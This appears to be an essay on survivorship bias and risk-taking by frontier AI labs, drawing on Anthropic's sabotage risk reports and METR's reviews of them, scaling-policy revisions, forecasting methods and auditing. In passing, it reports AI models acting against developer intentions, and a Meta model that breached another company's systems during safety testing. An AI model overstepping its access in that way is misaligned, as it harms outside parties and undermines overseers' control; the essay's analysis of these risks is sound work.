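In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions as "very low, but not fully negligible". In an August 2026 report, the company raised its rating to "low". People who treat near misses as successes usually lower their estimate of the danger. However, the August report covers the period up to 15 July, before most of these incidents became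 public, so the change may have had other causes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

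If Jurkovic and colleagues are right about why the risk was low, Anthropic's good record will be weaker evidence of safety with each more capable model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning that AI was speeding up AI research.

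## When is a bold bet justified after failures are counted?

A lab that knows its clean record proves little still has to decide whether to take the next risk. A bold bet can still be justified after failures are counted, because some arguments for taking risks don't depend on success stories like the Manhattan Project or Airbnb.

### The case for risk without famous winners

A few large gains can outweigh many losses. Suppose a venture fund puts $1 million into each of 100 startups. Ninety-five close and return nothing, four return $5 million each, and one returns $100 million. The fund gets back $120 million on the $100 million it invested. Survivorship bias can't explain this profit, because the total includes every failure. Cochrane's estimates for real startups are similarly skewed.

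The public may gain even more than the investors. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators since 1948 had kept about 2 percent of the value their innovations created, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If that is roughly right, private investors turn down many risks that would benefit society. But Nordhaus worked from productivity and profit statistics, which leave out harms such as pollution.

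Trying something on a small scale can also turn a bad bet into a good one. Suppose a project costs $20 million and has a 10 percent chance of being worth $100 million. On average it loses $10 million. If a $1 million trial would reveal whether the project works, the company would spend the $20 million only when the answer was yes, and its average result in millions would be

0.10 × (100 − 20) − 1 = 7

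A trial that fails nine times out of ten can still be worth running. Trials can also correct the mistaken fears that the hot stove effect produces, in which people avoid an option after a bad experience and so never learn whether it was better than it seemed. This argument assumes that the trial itself can't cause the harm people are worried about.

Delay can also do harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths.

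That is an enormous loss, but AI killing all 8 billion people alive would be a larger one. A year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of that happening by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion). Amodei himself argues for slowing down, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. But a delay by one careful lab might not reduce it at all if less careful labs carried on. A careful lab therefore has a further reason to take risks, since it may displace a less careful one by competing.

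### Google's chatbot before ChatGPT

Failures caused by caution can also be hard to see, because a product that a company decided not to launch may leave only a few internal emails, while a startup that closes leaves creditors and former employees. The usual example in AI is Google, whose researchers invented the transformer in 2017 and had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

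Documents from the time support the basic story. Google said in January 2020 that it was not releasing a public demonstration of its new chatbot, Meena, because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, and from August 2022 let small groups of people try it under tight restrictions. Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, had told staff that the company was moving more conservatively than a small startup because it had more reputation to lose.

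Google's motives are harder to establish, because outsiders can't tell how much of its delay came from concern for users and how much from concern for its search business. In March 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had repeatedly refused to let two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, release the chatbot, saying it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. But the report appeared after ChatGPT's success had made the refusals look foolish, and Google also had commercial reasons to hesitate. A chatbot might reduce clicks on search ads, and John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in early 2023 that an exchange with one probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

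It is also unclear how much the delay hurt Google. Google hurriedly announced a chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard getting a fact about a space telescope wrong, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. That loss came from a rushed launch as much as from the earlier caution, and Google is still a frontier lab. De Freitas and Shazeer had left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which released chatbots much more freely. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that one of its chatbots had contributed to his death. The lawsuit makes the Google executives' worries harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove that they were right.

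People remember Google's hesitation because a rival launched a similar product, ChatGPT, and it succeeded. If the public had rejected ChatGPT as it rejected Meta's Galactica two weeks earlier, Google's decision to wait would look wise, or nobody would discuss it. The case is good evidence that a company can lose its lead by being cautious, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

### Who bears the loss?

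The venture fund in the example can lose only the money it put in. Suppose each of its 100 startups also has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 billion of damage to outsiders, which the startup could not pay for. The expected damage is $1 billion, or 50 times the fund's profit of $20 million, but the fund's accounts still show a 20 percent gain. Economists call this damage an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision.

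The sum should also include benefits to outsiders. If the same startups created $2 billion of value for their customers, the public would gain more than it lost on average, though the people who benefited might not be the ones harmed. Societies accept many such risks, including those from cars and medicines, because the harm is limited and victims can usually get compensation.

Neither condition holds for the worst AI accidents. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that the insurance industry as a whole may lack "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In November investors bought $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, and the most they can lose as investors is what they paid. DMNews' *Anthropic's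 prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) notes that securities law required the company to warn those buyers, but nobody asked people who didn't buy shares whether they accepted the risk.

The labs would bear some of the loss themselves. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious accident at any frontier lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety as well as its own. But a company can't lose more than everything it owns, so a disaster that costs the public a hundred times that amount may cost the company no more than one that just bankrupts it.

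In a March interview, *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, Thompson (2026) pressed Jack Clark on why private companies should build AI for profit if it is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, which they cannot legally make. Clark compared AI to a factory that produces cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. He said a company's job is to find out which products are too dangerous to release and work with the government to hold them back. His answer covers which products leave the factory, but not who should decide whether to run a factory that could have an accident affecting everyone.

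### Ten double-or-nothing bets

A gamble can be profitable on average and still ruin almost everyone who keeps taking it. Suppose a gambler stakes everything she has on a 51 percent chance of doubling her money, and does this ten times. Each bet multiplies her expected wealth by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so after ten bets

expected wealth = 1.02¹⁰ = 1.22 times the original stake

chance of having anything left = 0.51¹⁰ = 0.0012

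Expected wealth rises by about 22 percent, but only 0.12 percent of players survive. If a million people start with $1,000, about 1,190 finish with $1,024,000 and the other 998,810 have nothing. A journalist who interviewed the millionaires would correctly learn that all of them had risked everything at every opportunity.

How the gambler divides her money makes all the difference:

| What she stakes in each of ten rounds | Average gain | Chance of losing everything |
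|---|---|---|
| Everything on one bet | 22% | 99.88% |
| Everything, spread equally over 10,000 independent bets | 22% | Practically zero |
| 2 percent of her money on one bet | 0.4% | Zero |

Spreading the money gives her the same average gain with almost no danger of ruin, which is why the portfolio argument works for a fund with many small, unrelated investments. Someone who can place only one bet at a time has to stake less. In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out what share of her money a bettor should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. When wins and losses are the same size, that share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 2 percent. Even after ten losses in a row, she would have 82 percent of her money left. Humanity can neither spread its bets nor stake less on a technology that might kill everyone, because there is only one world and no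 way to risk just 2 percent of it.

In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would accept a gamble with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said yes, assuming the two Earths would not affect each other. Cowen asked whether playing repeatedly would leave him with nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

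His answer is consistent if two Earths are worth exactly twice as much as one and only the average result matters. Most people reject at least one of those premises. They can reasonably think that the harm of losing our only civilisation would outweigh the benefit of gaining a second, or that nobody is entitled to make such a bet for other people.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The collapse shows what can happen when someone bets with other people's money. FTX's customers had deposited theirs for safekeeping or trading, and had not agreed to double-or-nothing bets. The collapse is not a clean test of Bankman-Fried's views on gambling, though, because taking customers' deposits is wrong whatever the odds.

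Bankman-Fried made a brilliant bet in 2022, when FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic for a stake of about 8 percent. The people winding up the bankrupt company sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped to repay customers. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion by the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, though this later slipped closer to $1 trillion. Even if later share issues had cut the stake to 2 percent, it would have been worth $20 billion at the lower valuation, more than twice the missing $8 billion. The investment was the rare kind whose gains can cover many losses, but FTX went bankrupt too early to collect them.

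A profit doesn't justify the bet that produced it. When Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison, he said that a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins does not deserve a shorter sentence for using the winnings to pay it back.

### Zuckerberg on misspending

Mark Zuckerberg defended a very large risk in September 2025 without citing any past success. Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, quotes him as saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate obviously", but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He argued that if superintelligence is possible in three years and Meta has built on a five-year timeline, the company will be out of position on the most important technology in history. Molla's short report for Sherwood News, *Zuckerberg*, includes his qualification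 that being too timid was the greater risk "at least for a company like Meta". He also thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble.

His argument is a comparison of two expected losses. Let q be the chance that superintelligence comes early, L what Meta would lose by being late, and W the money it would waste if superintelligence came later. Building fast makes sense for Meta if

q × L > (1 − q) × W

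With W at $200 billion and q at 50 percent, being late has to cost Meta more than $200 billion. If q is only 20 percent, it has to cost more than $800 billion. Zuckerberg's conclusion therefore needs several premises:

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | A critic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence could come years before a cautious plan expects it | Forecasts from people whose earlier misses are also on record | Sutskever's 2017 timetable was several years too early |
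| Being late would cost Meta more than the wasted money | What late entrants lost in similar markets | Google was late with a chatbot and is still a frontier lab |
| Meta can absorb the loss | Its cash flow and debts | Its capital spending recently exceeded the cash from its operations |
| Outsiders would not lose much | An estimate of the harm that faster building could do | His comparison covers only what might happen to Meta |

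The premise that Meta could afford the loss is the easiest to defend, because Meta earns so much from advertising. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes while owning only about 13 percent of the shares, so other shareholders would bear about $174 billion of a wasted $200 billion. They bought their shares knowing that he was in charge, so their position is very different from that of FTX's customers.

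Meta also seems to have put less care into the size of the investment than into the argument for it. At a White House dinner that month, Zuckerberg said Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A microphone then picked him up telling President Trump, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, later said the figure covered all its planned U.S. investment, including ordinary business operations.

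The argument is reasonable as a claim about Meta's own interests and could well be right, but it gives the public a much weaker reason to want Meta to hurry. Shareholders would lose money on a wasted data centre, while a dangerous system that Meta finished two years sooner could harm anyone. Karpf (2026) makes this complaint about the whole industry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calling an outright race for customers and investment "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

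### Anthropic's "calculated bet"

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behaviour it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that it is building what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier.

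Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers build AI and how societies govern it. This is a fair objection to the coin-tossing example, because care can't change a coin's odds. But a lab that takes the risk repeatedly needs extremely good odds, because even small chances of ruin add up. Amodei says the right choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

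The bet rests on four premises:

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Critics' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is coming regardless | Rivals match Anthropic's models without relying on its work | Karpf says nothing about AI's future is inevitable, and Anthropic is winning the race |
| Anthropic is more careful than the lab it displaces | Independent tests that treat all labs alike | Some safety researchers consider it the most dangerous lab |
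| Other labs copy its safety practices | Rivals adopt a practice because Anthropic did | They also have to match its speed |
| It will hold back when the danger is too great | Costly pauses under rules set in advance | Its rules have always left room for revision |

The claim that AI is coming regardless is strong if it means that some company would build it, since several already can, but it is weaker as a claim about timing. Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not build it first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. In the race to build an atomic bomb before Germany, the same questions had reassuring answers, because Germany was not ahead.

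Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. That could be true even if Anthropic is safer than its rivals. Suppose Anthropic has a 70 percent chance of building superintelligence first and a 10 percent chance of causing disaster if it does, while its rivals share the remaining 30 percent and have a 20 percent chance of causing disaster. Anthropic would then account for 7 percentage points of risk and all its rivals together for 6, because it is more likely to build superintelligence first, even though its chance of causing disaster if it does is half theirs.

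Amodei's main answer is a "race to the top", which he describes as showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody builds unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

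This adds a term to the earlier calculation of when a careful lab should enter a race. If rivals copy enough to lower their own risk by c, entry makes the world safer when

p × (r − s) + (1 − p) × c > d

With the earlier invented figures, entering is worthwhile if the extra hurry adds less than 5 percentage points of risk. If copying lowers the rivals' risk by 4 points, that limit rises to 7 points.

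There is some evidence that other labs copied Anthropic. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked leading labs for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. Amodei writes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

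He concludes that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy", and here he does rely on a survivor's history. The record shows that a lab can do safety research and make a great deal of money, but not that Anthropic has made the world safer. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, and the dangers he most fears would come from models more powerful than any so far.

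### What Anthropic told investors

The last premise, that Anthropic would hold back, can be checked against its prospectus, which warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also says there that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. In a November amendment, Anthropic added that it had previously failed to notice large accelerations in its own research, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). If it misses such accelerations again, it will find it hard to know when to hold back.

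Lawyers fill prospectuses with warnings because investors can sue over risks that a company left out, so a warning there is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks the harm is. Amodei's own estimate of the danger, which Nolan reports as 10 to 25 percent, is more specific. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, the company says it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), the development Amodei most wants to slow.

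Anthropic has more freedom to hold back than an ordinary public company. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance profit against the responsible development of AI. An independent trust can elect a majority of its directors, and the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, so shareholders can't easily force it to race. Mowshowitz replies that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, much depends on the judgement of the people who made the bet.

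Anthropic has also accepted losses on principle. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. This is strong evidence that Anthropic will turn down some business, but only indirect evidence that it would stop training a model while its rivals continued.

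Anthropic's written commitments on that point are weaker. The original scaling policy implied that Anthropic would pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but according to the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the policy also let the company revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic responded to warnings from its own staff by calling for the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable way" of pacing releases together. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. That position is defensible if a pause by one lab would hand the lead to a worse one, but it also means that a careful lab's presence at the frontier may not slow the frontier down.

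Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Stopping has become more expensive. Mills puts the company's computing commitments at $750 billion, some of which it must pay whether or not it has customers. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the November share sale at $131 billion. Adding all $81.3 billion that investors paid in that sale would bring the total to about $212 billion, or 28 percent of the commitments.

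## How can a lab draw sounder lessons from past cases?

A lab deciding whether to continue with a risky strategy will judge the risk partly by what happened to others. Several procedures could make that judgement depend less on the survivors. Some are much better supported than others, and most of the evidence comes from building projects, banks and aviation.

### Starting from the base rate

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and some colleagues in Israel were writing a school textbook on decision-making, which they expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert on the team, how similar teams had fared. In Kahneman's account in McKinsey Quarterly, Fox estimated that 40 percent had failed and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years, though he warned that the close match was a fluke.

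Fox had known about the other teams all along, but he had made the same forecast as everyone else. He had taken what Kahneman calls the inside view, which starts from the details of the plan, rather than the outside view, which starts from the results of similar cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. The same habit can also make them too cautious, because they judge each gamble alone when it is one of many, so the outside view doesn't always favour caution.

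A vivid story can outweigh a base rate. In *The outside view*, Collins describes an experiment in which people chose whether to take a medical treatment that worked 30 percent of the time. When they also read about a patient it had helped, 78 percent chose it, compared with 7 percent when they read about a patient it had not helped.

Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects using features that people could see at the start, records how all of them turned out, including the abandoned ones, and takes the average as a first estimate. Only then does the forecaster adjust for what is special about the new project:

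corrected forecast = class average + r × (own forecast − class average)

Here r is the correlation between earlier forecasts of this kind and the actual results. Suppose similar projects take eight years on average and a team expects to need two. If r is 0.25, the corrected forecast is 8 + 0.25 × (2 − 8), or 6.5 years. A team with no evidence that its forecasts are any good should set r at zero and use the average.

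*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the first practical use of the method, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected the line to cost £320 million. Past rail projects suggested that they would need £400 million to have an 80 percent chance of staying within budget. The line that opened in 2014 covers much of the same route and cost £776 million. The plans had changed by then, but even the £400 million estimate was probably too low.

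The evidence on construction costs is mostly favourable. In *Reference class forecasting* (2025), Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on this kind of forecasting. The method improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey, for example, but was hardly needed for Icelandic roads, where existing forecasts were already good. It did not improve forecasts in a long study of a large Danish project, because the estimators also had political aims. Sponsors can also cancel out the correction by submitting a lower initial estimate.

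Better cost forecasts do not guarantee better decisions. When researchers applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, it screened out some that lost money but also some that were worth building, and overall economic performance did not improve. Nobody has tested the method on a decision like whether to train a more powerful AI model.

### Do crash programmes succeed?

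A lab can try the method on the claim that crash programmes succeed. Eight well-known examples are the Manhattan Project, Apollo, Germany's V-2 rocket, the American nuclear-powered aircraft, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, the Strategic Defense Initiative, Japan's Fifth Generation and America's Strategic Computing. How often they succeeded depends heavily on which of them the lab includes, and on whether success means achieving a programme's purpose or only reaching its technical goal.

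| Reference class | Reached the technical goal | Achieved the main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The two that people usually cite | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| All eight | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The five military programmes | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| The three civilian programmes | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| The two that aimed at machine intelligence | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

None of these figures estimates the true success rate, because the list consists of well-known successes and failures. A fairer list would follow a rule written before anyone looked at the results. It might include every programme between 1940 and 2000 in certain countries that had a single technical goal, a deadline and a budget above a set amount in government accounts. The rule would also have to define success. The Manhattan Project, for example, would fail any test that included staying within budget.

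Suppose the rule produced 40 programmes, of which 10 succeeded, for a base rate of 25 percent. Suppose also that the basic science was already in place for 8 of the successes and 12 of the failures. A new programme with that advantage should be compared with those 20 cases, which gives it a 40 percent chance of success. A programme without it has a 10 percent chance.

An AI project might belong in both groups. The measured returns to scaling suggest that much of the science for building more capable models is in place, but the science for controlling superintelligence may not be. Someone who put the whole project in the first group would be giving the safety work better odds of success than the evidence supports.

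Matching on more features makes the comparison closer but leaves fewer cases. If each feature halves the class, three features reduce 40 programmes to 5. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 52 projects that found this trade-off between accuracy and reliability. Someone who wants the project approved should therefore not pick the features.

### Choosing between analogies

Leaders who have only one or two cases to go on usually reason by analogy. Puranam and colleagues tested how well people and AI do this, using 199 business students and 60 separate runs of GPT-4 as of September 2024. Each student and each run received two stories. In one, a doctor destroys a tumour by aiming several weak beams of radiation at it from different angles. In the other, rescued sailors say that dolphins pushed them to land. Biologists later discover that dolphins push swimmers in every direction, and that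 the sailors pushed away from land never came back to report it.

Each participant then had to solve one of two problems. The first was how to supply a factory when neither road nor rail alone could carry everything, and the radiation story helps to solve it. The second concerned a voluntary training course. Employees who completed it became 23 percent more productive, but when the company made everyone take it, productivity fell by 8 percent. The dolphin story suggests that this happened because employees who found the course unhelpful had been free to drop out of the trial.

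Only 20 percent of the students solved the training problem without a hint, although they had just read about the dolphins. Among students who were told that one of the stories could help, 37 percent solved it. GPT-4 solved it in 14 of 15 runs without the hint and in all 15 with it.

GPT-4 was much worse at judging which story applied. In all 30 runs with a hint, it named the right story as one it had used, but in 29 of them it also named the wrong one. One of its answers to the factory problem used the dolphins to propose underwater delivery drones. The 92 students who got a hint named the right story 30 times and the wrong one 12 times. They missed many useful analogies but accepted fewer bad ones than GPT-4.

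GPT-4 is far behind current models, so this is weak evidence about what AI can do now. The hint may also have led the model to use whatever stories it had. The students' results are more useful, because they suggest that people can know about survivorship bias and still not notice it. A prompt helped, but most students still missed the bias.

A lab could require anyone who cites a precedent to write down who dropped out of the sample, what caused the original result and whether the same cause is present now. Anyone citing the Manhattan Project would have to address several differences that Hatz lists, including that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is hard to detect and that private organisations do much of the development.

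### Learning from other organisations' failures

Organisations that nearly failed are easier to study than those that failed, because they are still around. In *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, Kim and Miner (2007) examined whether American commercial banks were more likely to survive after others had got into trouble. Banks learned more from trouble in their own area than from trouble elsewhere. They also learned more from other banks' near-failures than from outright failures, although for thrifts, which are savings institutions, the two were equally useful.

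Dahlin and colleagues suggest that a bank's near-failure is more informative than its failure because it shows both what went wrong and what fixed it, whereas people forget a bank that has closed. But studying only the banks that recovered also creates survivorship bias. If ten troubled banks cut their lending and two recover, their managers may recommend cutting lending, and nobody will hear from the other eight. A lab that studies how a rival recovered from an accident should also look for companies that tried the same remedy and failed.

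This evidence is fairly direct because Kim and Miner looked at whether banks survived, not just whether managers thought they had learned something. But the study was not an experiment, and regulators may watch an area more closely after a bank there gets into trouble. That could help other banks there survive even if their managers learned nothing.

A lab may not be able to draw sound lessons from a small amount of experience. In *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience* (2009), Kim, Kim and Miner found that banks' own successes and recoveries helped them survive only after they had a certain amount of such experience. A lab that has recovered from one serious incident may therefore be wrong about why it recovered.

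UW–Madison's *Study* (2000) describes earlier research in which Miner and her colleagues reviewed about 50 failures and near-failures in the histories of 33 industries. They advised firms to pool information with allies and to watch for competitors that disguise their failures. They also warned that when firms copy one another's successes, their industry becomes more uniform and so more vulnerable to changing conditions. AI labs that shared only their best practices would run the same risk.

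### Reporting near misses in confidence

Aviation has the best-known system for sharing reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

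The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if people report them within ten days, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

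Flying has become much safer since 1976, but it is hard to say how much the reports contributed, because aircraft also gained better engines and systems that warn of nearby ground or other planes. The reports also can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to file them. A rise in reports can even be a good sign. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that better-led units recorded more medication errors, apparently because their staff were more willing to admit them.

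Fear of blame keeps many errors hidden. Dahlin and colleagues report that people in health care often don't report errors because they don't trust managers to look for the real cause. Their distrust has some basis. Investigators had blamed operators for 70 to 80 percent of industrial accidents, but a re-examination that Charles Perrow reported put the true figure at 30 to 40 percent.

A confidential system for sharing warning signs might have helped AI labs in 2026. In early August, Meta became the third major lab to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). If OpenAI had confidentially shared its early warning signs from May, other labs might have checked their test environments sooner.

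Aviation's reporting system would be hard to copy exactly. Pilots can remain anonymous because there are thousands of them, but so few labs train frontier models that a report might identify the lab even with its name removed. A regulator also can't encourage reports by waiving penalties where none exist, or protect a lab from the reaction of customers and shareholders if a report leaks.

### Limits set in advance

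A run of successes can change how much risk an organisation considers acceptable, as it did at NASA before the Challenger disaster. Suppose a lab accepts a 1 percent risk of disaster for its first release, then raises its limit by a tenth after every release that goes well. After 20 releases, it will accept a risk of 6.7 percent. Even if it runs the full risk allowed each time, it has a 56 percent chance of completing those 20 releases without a disaster. More than half of such labs would therefore have a perfect record and see no reason to stop raising their limits. A limit written down beforehand prevents this, provided the lab keeps to it.

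Medical research offers some evidence that setting a standard in advance changes the conclusions people reach. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After that, researchers had to register their main measure of success beforehand, and only 2 of 25 trials found a significant benefit. Ordinary care had also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to do better, but the size of the drop suggests that researchers had previously been choosing their measures after seeing the results.

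Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy set a limit of this kind by committing the company to pause if safeguards fell behind. The pause would have covered both development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The third version of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what other labs did (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, adds that the company had hoped the industry would agree on the risks, but it had not. In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

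This case differs from NASA's because none of these reasons relies on a clean record as evidence that the danger was small. Anthropic again argues that a worse actor would take its place.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any lab worthless. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment like this if a company known for its caution won't keep it.

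Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them. Anthropic could likewise have foreseen in 2023 that competition would be the main pressure against a commitment to pause. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise based on wrong assumptions about other labs is not worth keeping if it makes the world more dangerous.

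Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, which can expose weak evidence, as METR's review did in October. But a review does not stop Anthropic from training a model. *TIME* reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This leaves the decision to the people under pressure. By 26 May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

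A lab could keep some flexibility without being able to drop a limit as soon as it becomes inconvenient. For example, it could announce any looser limit six months ahead and never apply it to a model already in training. It could also promise to pause if certain rivals did the same, which would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can check whether a lab follows its own rules. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may have to choose their auditors before they know exactly what the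 audits should cover.

The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord therefore does not legally require a company to hire an auditor or fix the problems the auditor finds. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much auditors' independence can matter. Factories there had to pay for pollution audits and chose their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly selected some factories for a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report illegal pollution as legal, and the factories then polluted less.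 This is the strongest evidence for any of these remedies, but it supports only independent audits, and smoke is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

Outsiders also need to know what standard a lab has passed. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, urged President Trump to publish the government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems. Nolan had reported in August that critics feared the secrecy would let Washington decide which companies got a head start. If the standards for audits are secret too, the public will struggle to tell a demanding audit from an easy one.

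### Too few cases and too many hidden ones

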